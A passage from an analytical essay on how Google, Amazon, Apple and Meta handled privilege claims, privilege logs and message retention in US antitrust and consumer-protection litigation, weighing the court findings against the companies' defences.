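The Justice Department's *Memorandum in Support of Plaintiffs' Motion to Sanction Google and Compel Disclosure* (2022), filed in the search case, shows how a business discussion can be withheld as legal advice. On July 16, 2019, a Google product manager emailed two supervisors, neither of them a lawyer, with his recommendation on a revenue-sharing negotiation with the phone maker LG and asked for their views. He also addressed the email to Kate Lee, one of Google's in-house lawyers, and began it with "PRIVILEGED & CONFIDENTIAL" and "Kate – please advise as needed". Lee never replied, and the last emails in the thread were only between two people who were not lawyers. Google withheld the whole thread. The government was a party to the case and chose this example to support its argument.

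An employee can make an email look privileged by including a lawyer's name and a privilege label. Years later, a team of lawyers may review the company's documents at speed. Reviewers commonly search for lawyers' names and for words such as "privileged", and set the matching documents aside. Releasing a privileged document by mistake may harm the client, while withholding a business email by mistake usually has no consequences, since nobody outside the company will read it. Reviewers therefore tend to withhold a doubtful email that has a lawyer's name and a label on it.

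The company next enters the email on its privilege log. An opponent who reads "request for legal advice" beside Lee's name can't tell whether the product manager wanted her opinion on a contract term or wanted to keep his views on LG out of a future lawsuit. The company must prove that a document is privileged, but in practice only when somebody challenges the entry. The opponent must use clues in the log, such as a lawyer who apparently never answered, to decide which entries to challenge. If the challenge looks strong, the company can withdraw its claim and produce the document. Over-claiming can help a company even if every claim eventually fails, because the opponent may already have questioned the relevant witnesses without the documents.

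A lawyer's silence is weak evidence by itself that a company abused the privilege. When the FTC questioned log entries of this kind in 2024, Amazon's outside lawyer answered that an in-house lawyer might have given the advice earlier in the thread, in a meeting or by phone. That is a fair description of how in-house lawyers work. A genuine request for legal advice is also privileged even if the lawyer never answers it. To show abuse rather than mistakes, an opponent needs evidence of why employees included the lawyer.

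### What Google taught its employees

The Justice Department found such evidence in Google's training programme "Communicate with Care". The department traces the programme to 2015 at the latest, when a slide on it appeared in the orientation for new employees. According to the speaker's notes, employees with a sensitive issue could "follow these steps to ensure your email communication is privileged": include a lawyer, add a privilege label and ask for advice. The department complains that Google did not ask employees in these notes to consider first whether they needed legal advice.

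Google gave more specific instructions to the teams that handled its agreements with phone makers and other distributors. These agreements were central to the government's search case. Some shared Google's search revenue, and others set the terms on which phones carried Google's apps. In December 2016, the year after the European Commission opened a formal investigation into Android, Google held a two-day training on the revenue-sharing agreements. The slides told employees to add a lawyer and a privilege label to "any written communication" about these agreements, and to ask for guidance. Google repeated the instruction on September 5, 2019, six days after the department issued its first formal demand in the search investigation.

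A company under antitrust investigation has good reason to want its lawyers to see what employees write about the contracts in question, which could justify copying lawyers in on all of it. But the company cannot justify labelling all of it as privileged, because hardly any commercial team writes mainly to get legal advice every time it discusses a deal.

Many employees seem to have treated adding a lawyer to an email thread as enough to make it privileged. In 2019 a director of product management asked whether someone could "put a lawyer on this thread and make it ACP", meaning attorney-client privileged. In 2016 an employee warned a colleague that a thread needed a lawyer "for this to be actually privileged", and the colleague added one. A vice president said he was including a lawyer because his message would contain "trigger words". The lawyer wrote none of the roughly 25 emails that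 followed.

Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, did the same. He sent an email about a forthcoming press story to Susan Wojcicki, another executive and not a lawyer, headed "Attorney Client Privileged". In it he wrote "Kent pls advice" to Kent Walker, who apparently never replied. Google withheld the email until the plaintiffs challenged it. Pichai has since admitted marking emails as privileged "just to indicate that they were confidential", according to a filing summarised in Edelman's *Google Discovery Violations in In re Google Digital Advertising Antitrust Litigation*. If so, he may have misunderstood the label and not meant to deceive anyone. His explanation also means that a privilege label on a Google email was poor evidence that anyone wanted legal advice.

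The department's figures do not establish how common the abuse was. The department searched the documents it could already read for stock phrases such as "please advise" within five words of the first names of five Google lawyers, and found 9,329 matches. Some of those requests were surely genuine. The department also says Google's outside lawyers withdrew privilege claims on tens of thousands of documents after challenges.

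A random sample would be a better guide, and a dispute over unanswered emails to Google's lawyers produced something close to one. Google reviewed 210 withheld documents again and dropped its privilege claim on 12% of them. The other 88% stayed privileged, which helps Google's case. The judge reasoned that, at the same rate, about 1,920 of the 16,000 documents in dispute would not be privileged. He told Google to re-review any of the 16,000 that it had not already rechecked, with the same care it had given the sample, according to the law firm Proskauer.

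Google (2022) answered the department's motion by calling its guidance standard for the industry. One of its presentations told employees that marking a document as privileged "does not make it so", and asked them to imagine their emails printed in *The New York Times*. The warning is legally correct, but it is difficult to reconcile with speaker's notes that promised to "ensure" privilege, and the emails suggest that at least some employees relied more on the promise than on the warning. In February 2024 the government drew the court's attention to chats in which Google's lawyers discussed "fake privilege". *Google Attys' 'Fake Privilege' Comments Cited In Search Suit* (Atkins, 2024) explains that the phrase means involving a lawyer unnecessarily to make an exchange confidential.

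Judge Amit Mehta, who heard the search case, called the email policy "eyebrow raising" at a 2022 hearing but thought it probably not sanctionable, according to the ABA Journal's *Google's 'privileged' email labeling, said to prevent lawsuit disclosure, was 'eyebrow raising,'*. When he ruled against Google in August 2024, he was "taken aback" by its efforts to avoid a paper trail but imposed no sanction for the training, according to Jenner & Block's *Key Takeaways from United States v. Google*. In the advertising case, Judge Leonie Brinkema wrote that Google's "misuse of the attorney-client privilege may well be sanctionable" but saw no need to decide, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Illegally Monopolized Ad Tech Markets, Judge Says*. Judge James Donato, in the Play Store litigation, was the most critical, describing a "frankly astonishing abuse" of privilege designations "to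 suppress discovery".

These judges had seen much more of the record than any outsider, so their agreement deserves considerable weight. But Mehta and Brinkema were commenting on a question they did not have to resolve. Timing is part of the government's difficulty, because judges sanction misconduct in litigation and Google gave much of this training years before the search suit began. If an employee mislabelled an email in 2016, Google withheld it only later, when its lawyers accepted the label during discovery.

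### Amazon's Prime documents

The clearest finding that a large technology company over-claimed privilege during a lawsuit comes from the FTC's case over Amazon Prime. The agency accused Amazon of enrolling customers in Prime without their clear consent and making it hard to cancel. It began investigating in March 2021 and sued in June 2023. In October 2022, one of Amazon's in-house lawyers certified under penalty of perjury that the company had given its basis for withholding documents in its privilege logs and that its responses were complete and true.

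In January and April 2024, the FTC asked Amazon to review its privilege claims again. Amazon's outside lawyer replied that the company had already done a "thorough pre-production review". About a year later, Amazon re-reviewed its logs and withdrew its claims on 91% of the entries. It gave the FTC 69,909 documents in batches that ran from April until May 22, 2025. Discovery had closed on April 25, and the trial was due in September. The late batches held more than twice as many documents as the 29,998 Amazon had produced during the whole investigation, before the FTC decided to sue.

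In *Federal Trade Commission v. Amazon.com, Inc* (2025), a July 2025 order from the US District Court for the Western District of Washington, Judge John Chun described some of the withheld emails. In one exchange, an employee who was not a lawyer told another to treat anything about accidental sign-ups as "P&C", presumably short for "privileged and confidential". His stated reason was "the subscription clarity issues", which were the subject of the FTC's case. He complained that "P&Cing docs sucks" and described it as "a lot of adding lawyers to threads". In a thread headed "Prime Customer Confusion", another employee added an in-house lawyer and said this was to make it P&C. Chun found no apparent legal advice or request for advice in that thread.

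Jamil Ghani, an Amazon executive and a defendant in the case, sent colleagues a news article about the FTC's questions to the company and told them to be "diligent" about "marking docs and emails". In its log, Amazon described his email as "[d]iscussing or relating to legal advice regarding Amazon's company policies". Chun found no discussion of legal advice in it. The FTC later asked Ghani under oath whether he had ever told anyone to mark a document as privileged regardless of whether they were seeking legal advice. He said he had not. His email doesn't flatly contradict that answer, since he might have meant that colleagues should mark documents accurately, but the FTC's lawyers could not ask him about the email while Amazon was withholding it.

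One email connects excessive privilege claims with deletion. After a meeting about "unintentional Prime sign-ups", an in-house lawyer told employees to delete a PowerPoint file because of its "sensitive content and lack of Privileged & Confidential markings", and to confirm the deletion by email. A copy survived, and Chun found no legal advice in it.

Amazon said that business and legal advice were "especially difficult" to tell apart. Chun replied that it had not explained any close call. Rule 37(e), which covers lost evidence, did not apply because the documents still existed, so he used his inherent power to sanction bad-faith conduct in litigation. He applied the demanding "clear and convincing" standard of proof and found that Amazon's conduct was "tantamount to bad faith" because it had withheld almost 70,000 documents, some until the eve of the discovery deadline and others until after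 it. The company appeared to have wanted a tactical advantage.

The 91% figure may overstate how many of Amazon's claims were unjustified, because a company may abandon claims it could have defended in order to end a dispute. The FTC also chose the emails that the judge discussed, so they may not be typical. Even so, Amazon's own lawyers made the second assessment, and a reversal on that scale is hard to explain by a few difficult judgments.

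The previous month's order in *Federal Trade Commission v. Amazon.com, Inc* (Chun, 2025) had already given the FTC 90 more days of discovery and its legal costs for that work. It also barred Amazon from using documents it had produced after March 19 to support its own case without permission. Amazon had agreed to most of these terms. In July, Chun added only an admonition to the company and its lawyers, and warned that similar conduct might bring heavier sanctions. Amazon settled in September 2025 for $2.5 billion, a few days into the trial, without admitting wrongdoing.

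Chun will also preside over the trial in the FTC's separate antitrust case against Amazon, so his Prime order serves as a warning to the company there too. The two sides were still disputing privilege in that case in 2026. The case has also involved a large re-review, arguments over clawback and the dispute over Amazon's litigation-hold notices.

### Apple's plans for obeying an injunction

In the dispute between Apple and Epic Games, the withheld documents concerned Apple's compliance with a court order. In 2021, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers in California ordered Apple to let app developers direct customers to ways of paying outside the App Store. The order took effect in January 2024. Apple allowed developers to link to outside payment options, but it charged a 27% commission on purchases made through those links, compared with its usual 30% inside an app, and restricted the links' wording,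 placement and design. Epic complained that these terms violated the order.

At a hearing in May 2024, Judge Gonzalez Rogers became concerned that Apple was withholding information about how it had reached these decisions and had prepared a justification for court afterwards. She ordered Apple to produce all its documents on the subject. Apple withheld about 55,000 of them as privileged. It later re-reviewed its privilege claims, and special masters examined the results. On February 4, 2025, Gonzalez Rogers found that "sanctions are warranted". Apple responded that it had acted in good faith and blamed Epic, according to the Daily Journal's *Apple fights sanctions over withheld App Store documents* (2025). Apple eventually withdrew or lost most of its claims, but the two sides were still contesting a magistrate judge's rulings on some documents at the end of May 2025, according to the Daily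 Journal's *Privilege battle brews in Apple-Epic dispute* (2025).

Apple's internal records showed that it was looking for a way to comply with the order without losing revenue. In 2023 it compared two plans, one with no commission and tight restrictions on links, the other with a 27% commission and few restrictions. It chose to combine the 27% commission with the tight restrictions. Apple had concluded that a discount of three percentage points was too small for many developers to adopt the links, since processing a payment elsewhere would cost them more than 3%. It had also studied what it called "breakage", the share of customers who would give up when a link took them out of the app, and estimated how much breakage would leave developers worse off for using links.

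The record also undercut Apple's claim that it had based the rate on a report from a consulting firm, Analysis Group. Apple seems to have settled on the rate in July 2023, but the report was dated January 2024. Gonzalez Rogers called Apple's reliance on it a "sham". On April 30, 2025, she held Apple in contempt and referred the company and one of its officers to prosecutors for possible criminal contempt.

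On appeal, Apple argued that the trial judge had relied on privileged material. In *Epic Games, Inc. v. Apple Inc.* (Smith, 2025), a unanimous Ninth Circuit panel rejected that argument. Apple wanted the court to use the D.C. Circuit's looser "a primary purpose" test. The panel again left open whether the Ninth Circuit should adopt it, because it thought Apple would lose under either test.

Apple's brief discussed only two documents in detail, both presentations about how to respond to the injunction. One opened with a screenshot of the court's order and the other with a list of its requirements. Apple pointed out that the court's order had prompted the work. Smith answered that this did not give the presentations a legal purpose. The later slides compared the options by their effect on revenue and did not assess the strength of Apple's legal position. Apple had already blacked out the passages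 that contained legal advice, and Smith considered the rest "classic business advice".

This reasoning matters for any company whose business staff analyse a legal threat. A similar question arose in the remedies phase of Google's advertising case. Employees outside Google's legal department had studied since at least 2020 how the company might sell parts of its advertising business. Courthouse News reported that the government wanted those studies and called them factual, while Google was claiming privilege. Google's position differs from Apple's because a study prepared because of expected litigation may qualify as work product even if it contains no legal advice. The work-product test does take into account what caused a document to be prepared.

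The Apple contempt ruling alarmed some companies' top lawyers, as the title of Best Law Firms' *General Counsel Warn Apple Ruling Threatens Attorney-Client Privilege* indicates. The privilege part of the ruling looks secure for now. The Ninth Circuit upheld the contempt finding but told the trial judge to reconsider her complete ban on commissions. In *Apple Inc. v. Epic Games, Inc* (2026), the Supreme Court then limited its review to whether a judge can hold a party in contempt for violating the "spirit" of an injunction. That appeal was still pending in November 2026, when Epic filed the brief described in Law360's *'No Fair Ground Of Doubt'*.

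### Meta's researchers and their lawyers

The District of Columbia sued Meta in October 2023, alleging that it had broken the District's consumer-protection law. Much of the related litigation concerns how Instagram and Facebook affect teenagers' mental health. During discovery, Meta produced four documents in which its researchers passed on or discussed what its lawyers had told them. The District told Meta that the documents might contain legal advice, and Meta took them back. The District then asked Judge Yvonne Williams to rule that Meta could not withhold them.

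Williams read the documents privately and described them in the D.C. Superior Court's *Order Granting the District's Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege* (2025), dated October 23. In two of them, researchers relayed advice to remove parts of their research that showed Meta knew of teenage users' developmental vulnerability, because government enforcers could use that material. In another, researchers discussed lawyers' efforts to block or redesign research on harm to teenagers' mental health because of the risk in lawsuits. The last concerned a presentation for executives on teenagers' exposure to harmful content. Williams noted that the lawyers used verbs including "remove", "block" and "limit".

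The District made three arguments for overcoming the privilege, and Williams rejected two. Meta's privilege log was inadequate, but she would not strip the privilege on that ground because both sides seemed to agree that the documents contained privileged communications. The District also argued that Meta had waived the privilege, partly because an executive had publicly denied in 2021 that the company buried unwelcome research. She held that general public statements on a topic do not waive privilege unless they reveal the legal advice itself. Waiver has also been an issue in OpenAI's privilege dispute over deleted datasets.

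Williams accepted the argument based on the crime-fraud exception. Courts in the District also apply the exception to other misconduct that is "fundamentally inconsistent with the basic premises of the adversary system". They require only probable cause, meaning facts that would lead a reasonable person to believe that the exception applies. The federal courts had combined many suits against social-media companies into one proceeding in California in October 2022, and the documents dated from November 2022 to July 2023. In her view, Meta's lawyers had therefore advised changes to the research to obscure the company's liability while litigation on the same subject was under way. She added in a footnote that she was not deciding whether Meta had in fact committed a crime, fraud or misconduct.

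This accusation is more serious than that of over-labelling, but less settled. Advice to remove a finding because enforcers might see it is troubling if the finding is true and the lawyers wanted it to disappear. But lawyers also edit drafts, warn against conclusions that data do not support, and tell clients which new studies would create legal risk. A company has no general duty to conduct research that could hurt it in court. Whether the advice was improper depends on what the researchers removed, whether the original findings were kept elsewhere, and whether the company had a duty to preserve them. Williams did not work through those questions in her order, and found that the communications "speak for themselves".

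Judges have split over the same four documents. California rulings on them followed in January 2026, and in July 2026 Meta tried unsuccessfully to undo the D.C. ruling. Differences in the law explain much of the disagreement. In civil cases, the Ninth Circuit requires the party invoking the crime-fraud exception to show that it more likely than not applies, which is harder than showing probable cause. California's Evidence Code, which applies in state courts, refers to a crime or a fraud and has no equivalent of the District's broader category of misconduct. California law also generally prevents a judge from ordering a party to reveal an attorney-client communication so that the judge can decide whether it is privileged. A D.C. judge can read the message and act on a reasonable suspicion that the lawyers were undermining the litigation, while a California judge may see the same conduct as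 aggressive legal advice that does not amount to fraud.

The facts are also open to interpretation. A researcher's summary of a lawyer's advice is second-hand and may omit the lawyer's reasons. "Remove" could refer to one unsupported sentence in a draft or to the only record of an accurate result. A judge who thinks the messages need explaining will want more evidence from Meta's lawyers and researchers before setting the privilege aside, whereas Williams thought the messages were enough on their own.

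### Privilege logs since December 2025

The federal rule changes of December 2025 address how and when each side describes the documents it withholds as privileged, but they do not change what counts as privileged. Under the amended Rule 26(f), the two sides must discuss these arrangements early and report to the judge on that discussion. Rule 16 now lets the judge write the arrangements into the scheduling order. The committee that drafted the amendments warned in a note that a list of withheld documents delivered near the end of discovery can cause serious problems. It suggested that parties hand over their descriptions in stages, as they produce documents.

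If Amazon and the FTC had agreed on such a schedule in the Prime case, the agency could have tested the claims much sooner. It received most of the log entries on August 16, 2024, fourteen months after it sued and eight months before discovery closed. But an early log might still have been dishonest, and Amazon resisted a second review even after the FTC raised specific concerns. To use the new rules against over-claiming, a judge could order an early check of a random sample, like the 210 Google documents, and expand the review if many claims failed.

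The amendments could also make over-claiming harder to detect. Because listing documents one by one is expensive, the committee encouraged parties to consider cheaper methods, such as describing them by category or leaving some kinds off the log. The FTC became suspicious of Amazon because individual log entries showed lawyers who had received emails and apparently not answered them. An entry for "4,000 emails with in-house counsel about subscriptions" would save a great deal of work, but it would hide that detail.

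Agreements about privilege logs can also cause trouble in related cases. Meta argued in the District that a protocol from the federal proceeding in California excused it from the ordinary duty to log the four documents. Williams was "perplexed" by that argument.

The new rules apply only to lawsuits in federal court. State courts and the D.C. Superior Court have their own rules, and the FTC's regulations govern the logs that companies submit during its investigations. When Amazon's in-house lawyer certified the Prime logs in October 2022, the FTC would not sue for another eight months, so no judge could hold a planning conference.

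## The companies' case for short retention and broad privilege

A business may discard most of its documents before anyone sues or investigates it, and it may always consult its lawyers in private. Google, Amazon, Apple and Meta have relied on one or both of these freedoms in court. Trade associations have defended the freedom to consult lawyers in private on behalf of thousands of other companies, most of which are not accused of misusing it. The arguments support the general rules more strongly than they support what these four companies did.

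### Deleting records before a dispute

No general American law requires a business to keep everything its employees write. Specific rules require companies to keep some records, such as tax papers and stockbrokers' messages to customers, but a company may delete the rest until the duty to preserve begins. Even Judge Donato, who sanctioned Google, accepted that the company could choose any retention period for its chats until litigation was in prospect.

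The Supreme Court's decision in *Arthur Andersen v. United States* (2005) also supports the companies' case. Andersen audited Enron, an energy company that collapsed in 2001. As regulators began asking about Enron's accounts, Andersen's managers reminded employees to follow the firm's document policy, and employees shredded large quantities of paper. A jury convicted the firm of corruptly persuading its staff to destroy documents, but the Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction. Chief Justice Rehnquist wrote that companies commonly adopt retention policies "in part to keep certain information from getting into the hands of others", including the government. He added that a manager who tells staff to follow a valid policy does nothing wrong "under ordinary circumstances".

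That passage is the best answer to the 2008 email in which Google's top lawyer announced the chat default while warning of pending legal matters. In Rehnquist's view, a company does not act wrongfully merely because it wants to leave fewer papers for future opponents. But he was interpreting a criminal statute. The Court overturned Andersen's conviction because the trial judge had let jurors convict even if Andersen honestly thought its conduct was lawful, and had not required them to link the shredding to any particular proceeding. The Court did not relax the civil duty to suspend a deletion policy once a lawsuit is expected. Congress had also already passed a broader law in 2002 against destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation, including one that has not yet begun.

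### Privacy, hacking and cost

Companies also have reasons for short retention unrelated to lawsuits. European data-protection law requires them to keep personal data no longer than they need it, and employees' messages contain a lot of personal data. California's privacy statute sets a similar limit and has covered employees since 2023. U.S. agencies also penalize excessive retention. In 2023 the FTC and the Justice Department accused Amazon of keeping children's voice recordings from its Alexa assistant for too long. Amazon denied breaking the law and paid $25 million to settle.

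Deleting messages leaves less for hackers to steal. In 2014 hackers published a huge cache of emails from Sony Pictures, including executives' insults about actors. Amazon says its executives moved to Signal because of the hacking of Jeff Bezos's phone.

These are good reasons for a routine timer, but they do not justify leaving the timer on for employees who have received a litigation hold. The European regulation exempts data needed for a legal claim from its right to erasure. A company worried about hackers can copy the messages of the few hundred people under a hold into a restricted archive.

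The companies' argument about cost is harder to dismiss. The committee that drafted Rule 37(e) said fear of sanctions had led litigants to spend too much on preservation. *Where the Money Goes* (2012), a study by Nicholas Pace and Laura Zakaras for the RAND Corporation, a research institute, examined 57 large document productions by eight very large companies. The median production cost about $1.8 million. Review by lawyers accounted for about 73% of the cost, processing the files for 19% and collecting them for 8%. The companies could not say what preservation itself had cost, because they did not track it systematically.

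The study shows that reading documents is expensive, which is a reason to limit what the parties search and review. That expense is a weaker reason to delete text messages, which take up very little storage. Pace and Zakaras also thought software could replace much of the reading, and the software has improved enormously since 2012. The argument is weaker still in Google's case, because Donato found the company had never assessed what saving its chats would cost.

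### Whether a chat is like a talk in the corridor

No court has required a business to record its employees' corridor conversations. Companies argue that chat has replaced much of that talk, especially among people who work in different places, and that an opponent should not get a transcript merely because people now type. People also joke, exaggerate and guess in chat, and a lawyer can make any of this look sinister years later.

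Google relied on a version of this argument when Epic and the other plaintiffs asked for sanctions in the Play Store litigation. In *Defendants' Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion for Sanctions* (2022), Google's lawyers said that employees mostly used chat for short "pings" about logistics, and they quoted three executives who had testified to this. They added that Google had preserved more than 176,000 chats and that its reviewers had found only 3,084 of them, or less than 1.8%, relevant enough to produce. At a hearing that May, Donato had called chats "the tail on the dog" compared with emails and memos as a source of good evidence.

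The 1.8% figure is less informative than it looks because it describes only the chats that survived. Google's argument would be strong if employees under a hold had turned history on for relevant subjects, as Google asked, because the surviving chats would then contain more relevant material than the deleted ones. If employees had instead turned history off for sensitive subjects, the deleted chats would be more relevant. In February 2023 Google produced about 52,000 more chats on Donato's orders, according to Courthouse News. After hearing more evidence, Donato changed his mind about the value of chats and concluded that employees had routinely used them for substantive business.

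The comparison with a corridor conversation also fails legally, because a typed message is already a record, and a party has to keep it if it is relevant. The duty to preserve does not require anyone to create a record of what was said aloud. Google's own training also undermined the comparison by presenting history-off chat as a safer alternative to email, which Google does keep.

Even so, the companies are right that stricter retention would not give investigators everything that employees now delete, because some people would talk instead of writing. In one of the Google messages that Ben Edelman collected, an employee named Roshan Khan asks a colleague to turn history off or else talk in "Vcs", presumably video calls. A rule that saved every chat would have preserved that request but not the sensitive remarks, which Khan would have made aloud.

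The Sedona Conference, a research group of judges, lawyers and academics whose guidance courts often cite, took a middle position in its *Commentary on Ephemeral Messaging* (2021). It asked courts and regulators to recognise that disappearing messages can serve real business purposes, including privacy and security, and not to treat their use as suspicious in itself. It also expected organisations to choose their applications deliberately, write policies for using them and manage the risk of losing evidence. It said that a party's duty to preserve evidence should be reasonable and proportionate.

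Neither Google nor Amazon did very well by that standard. Google had a written policy, but left employees to carry it out and did not check whether they did. Amazon's leaders had used Signal for about a year and a half before the company gave them any guidance on secure messaging. Both companies could have complied while keeping their timers on for the rest of their staff.

### Google's answers in the advertising cases

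Google has made much the same defence in each of the three lawsuits over its advertising business. It says its opponents complained too late and cannot prove intent or show any harm.

The complaint about delay is strongest in Virginia. The Justice Department sued there on January 24, 2023, but asked for sanctions only on August 2, 2024, less than six weeks before the trial. Google had told the department about the 24-hour timer before the suit began. *DOJ Waited Too Long On Chats Deletions, Google Says* (Koenig, 2024) reports Google's argument that the department had waited too long and was missing no evidence. Federal rules set no deadline for a sanctions motion of this kind. In *Goodman v. Praxair* (2009), a ruling that judges in the region often follow, a Maryland judge considered how long after discovery a party had complained and how close the trial was. Delay matters because a judge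 who learns of a loss early can order more depositions or searches to make up for it, but can do little except punish if the trial is about to start.

The plaintiffs replied that Google had never disclosed six facts to them, including the default setting, the lack of checks on employees, and instructions from in-house lawyers to keep history off. That explains the early part of the delay better than the later part, because Judge Donato published several of those facts in March 2023 and the plaintiffs waited another sixteen months.

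Google made the same argument about timing in the states' ad tech case in Texas, saying the request for sanctions came too late (Perlman, 2025, *Google Says Sanctions Bid In Texas Ad Tech Case Too Late*). It repeated the argument in New York, where advertisers are suing, and dismissed their criticism of its "Communicate with Care" training as a late discovery motion "dressed up" as something else (MLex, 2025, *Google opposes adverse inference in US advertisers' monopolization suit*).

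Google told the Virginia court that the plaintiffs needed clear and convincing evidence that it had specifically intended to deprive them of evidence. Its lawyers had argued more fully against a finding of intent in the Play Store case. They said a company that wanted to hide evidence would hardly have saved its employees' email automatically, sent hold notices with instructions about chats, and followed them with four reminders within eight months. Google had also offered to show the plaintiffs the relevant parts of those notices, but they had declined, calling the notices irrelevant.

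These steps are evidence of good faith, but they can also be read unfavourably. A company that saves email carefully and chat carelessly may think chat trivial, or it may have taught its staff to put sensitive matters in chat. Donato, who heard the witnesses, accepted the second explanation. In the New York case, the advertisers need only show that intent is more likely than not, under the Second Circuit's binding decision in *Hoffer*.

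Google based its argument about prejudice on the size of the surviving record. In the Play Store case it had produced more than 3.1 million documents and 13 terabytes of data, which the plaintiffs' experts had used to write nearly 2,000 pages of reports. Google cited *Matthew Enterprise v. Chrysler* (2016), in which a car dealership had lost emails. The judge found no prejudice from the loss of internal emails, because Chrysler had made no "plausible, concrete suggestions" about what they might have said. He found prejudice from the loss of emails with customers, because the case depended on why customers had bought their cars elsewhere.

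That is a fair test, and an opponent can meet it without recovering the message. In an antitrust case, executives' candid reasons for a contract or a price are often in dispute, and formal papers written with lawyers in mind may leave those reasons out. The argument also depends on the one about intent, because once a judge finds that a company meant to deprive its opponent of evidence, Rule 37(e) no longer requires separate proof of prejudice. In its reply in the search case, the U.S. Department of Justice argued on that basis that the court should presume prejudice.

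### Why companies want a broad privilege

*Upjohn v. United States* (1981) is the leading Supreme Court decision on corporate privilege. Accountants had discovered that a subsidiary of Upjohn, a drug company, had paid foreign officials to win business. Upjohn's general counsel sent a confidential questionnaire to managers abroad, and lawyers interviewed employees. The company reported the payments to the government, and the tax authorities then demanded the employees' answers. A lower court had limited the privilege to senior managers who could act on legal advice. The Supreme Court rejected that limit because junior employees often hold the facts the lawyers need, and employees may not be frank if an opponent can read what they say. It also said that an uncertain privilege "is little better than no privilege at all". The Court thought investigators would lose little because they could still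 question the same employees about the same facts.

*Upjohn* is a weaker justification for much of what Google and Amazon withheld. Upjohn's employees were answering a lawyer's questions so that the lawyer could advise the company. A product manager who copies a lawyer on a commercial negotiation and expects no reply is not confiding in the lawyer. The privilege also belongs to the company, which can waive it and give an employee's account to prosecutors. Lawyers routinely warn employees of this before an interview. Employees who understand the warning have less reason to be frank, so the privilege may encourage executives to order inquiries more than it encourages staff to talk.

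Companies have a better argument about messages that mix business and legal matters. TechNet, which represents technology companies, and the Association of Corporate Counsel, which represents more than 47,000 in-house lawyers, made it in support of Apple's appeal in *Brief of TechNet & Association of Corporate Counsel as Amici Curiae* (2025). They said that executives often do not know which legal question to ask, so they describe a plan and rely on the lawyer to spot the problem. The number of in-house lawyers in the United States had grown by 81% since 2008, nearly four times as fast as the number in law firms. Start-ups especially depend on them because some outside lawyers charge $2,000 an hour or more. Yet several trial courts in the Ninth Circuit presume that communications with outside lawyers are for legal advice and refuse to presume the same for in-house lawyers.

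The two groups therefore asked the Ninth Circuit to adopt the D.C. Circuit's looser test for mixed messages. Another business group, Lawyers for Civil Justice, made the same request and called the stricter test "unworkable in practice". TechNet's general counsel, Drew Hudson, predicted "blind compliance" if companies could not rely on their in-house lawyers, according to 9to5Mac's *Tech groups back Apple in fight over attorney–client privilege limits*.

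The groups argued that analysing the business reasons for Apple's 27% commission was legal work, because the judge had tested whether Apple obeyed her order partly by asking whether the commission had a business justification. The Ninth Circuit did not accept that Apple's presentations were legal advice. The groups' argument would also apply well beyond Apple, because compliance with laws on pricing, pollution and product safety depends on business or engineering facts. A company could claim privilege for almost any study of those facts once a lawyer had joined the discussion.

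The complaint about uncertainty is more convincing, because the federal circuits apply different tests and a company can rarely know in advance where someone will sue it. In Bloomberg Government's *Apple Ruling Raises Business Fear of Legal Privileges Eroding*, Susanna McDonald, the association's chief legal officer, said only the Supreme Court could settle the matter. In Apple's case, the Court has agreed to consider a different question.

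Companies also say that wrongful withholding is often an honest mistake. If reviewers misjudge 2% of 300,000 documents, they will make 6,000 mistakes without anyone intending to hide anything. Apple made a similar defence, blaming its document-review vendors, a short deadline and the size of Epic's request. Judge Gonzalez Rogers found this "not credible" because almost all the mistakes "flow in one direction: toward withholding and redacting", as Best Law Firms reported.

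Her inference is reasonable but not conclusive, since a cautious reviewer who fears exposing a client's secrets will also err mostly toward withholding. The rate of error is a better guide. Honest caution could explain why Google dropped 12% of its claims after rechecking a sample of withheld emails, but it can hardly explain why Amazon withdrew 91% of its claims in the Prime case.

### The Chamber's brief for Meta

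In the Meta case, the business groups were defending advice that undoubtedly came from lawyers. In *Brief Amici Curiae of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and NetChoice, an association of online businesses, asked the D.C. Court of Appeals to overturn Judge Williams's finding that the crime-fraud exception covered four documents about Meta's research on teenagers. They argued that lawyers tell clients every day how to avoid creating damaging documents, and cited a guide for in-house lawyers called *Ten Steps to Avoid Creating the Internal Document from Hell*. An employee who writes "this is negligence" may be wrong or using the word loosely, but an opponent will quote it to a jury. They said that if advice that makes a company's liability harder to prove counts as misconduct, hardly any advice about legal risk is safe.

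They also attacked a second reason Williams gave in January 2026, when she refused to reconsider her ruling. She wrote that the messages, taken as true, were direct evidence of a consumer fraud. The groups answered that evidence of a fraud is different from advice that helps someone commit one. Under her reasoning, an opponent could defeat the privilege by alleging fraud and pointing to a relevant message.

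Their best point was that a federal court in California had looked at the same four documents, then asked Meta for an explanation and received sworn statements from the employees, while Williams had declined to consider the employees' statements. The federal court found no sign that anyone had destroyed research, and noted that the versions from before and after the lawyers' advice both still existed. A state court in Los Angeles held that lawyers may advise on the direction of research and on whether to publish it, as long as nobody destroys the evidence or conceals it in litigation. Meta told Bloomberg that "no research findings were deleted or destroyed", according to Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules*. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Loses Bid to Block Internal Docs on Teen Mental Health* (2025) pointed out that Williams had not decided whether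 Meta followed the advice.

If the original research survives and Meta has handed it over, investigators have lost much less than the word "remove" suggests. But the groups' own examples also show why investigators worry. One legal manual they cite recommends telling managers to stop writing memos about a dispute, which is lawful but means those records are never created.

The appeals court refused to intervene on July 16, 2026. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce summarises the decision as holding that Williams had made no "clear and indisputable error", the demanding standard for a mandamus order. Mealey's *D.C. Panel Denies Mandamus Petition Concerning Crime-Fraud Exception* (2026) quotes the judges as seeing no "adequate basis for mandamus relief". Neither phrase is an endorsement of her reasoning, so a court could still reject it on a later appeal.

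### What the two sides accept and where they part

Enforcers and companies agree on more of the law than their filings suggest. Both accept that a company may delete what it likes until it reasonably expects a lawsuit or investigation, and must then take reasonable steps to keep relevant material. They also agree that a lawyer's name on an email does not make it privileged, and Google told its own employees this.

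Enforcers and companies disagree about whether a company that can save every chat centrally acts reasonably when it asks employees to save their own. Enforcers also argue that the deletion default Google chose in 2008, with lawsuits in mind, helps show why it left automatic deletion on in 2020. Google says its hold notices and reminders show the opposite. The two sides also dispute how much business analysis a company can withhold as privileged because a lawyer took part in it.

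Google and enforcers also disagree about what was in the missing messages. Google says they were mostly about meetings and lunch, while enforcers say they contained the candid reasoning that employees kept out of email.

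## How much evidence was lost, and whether it changed outcomes

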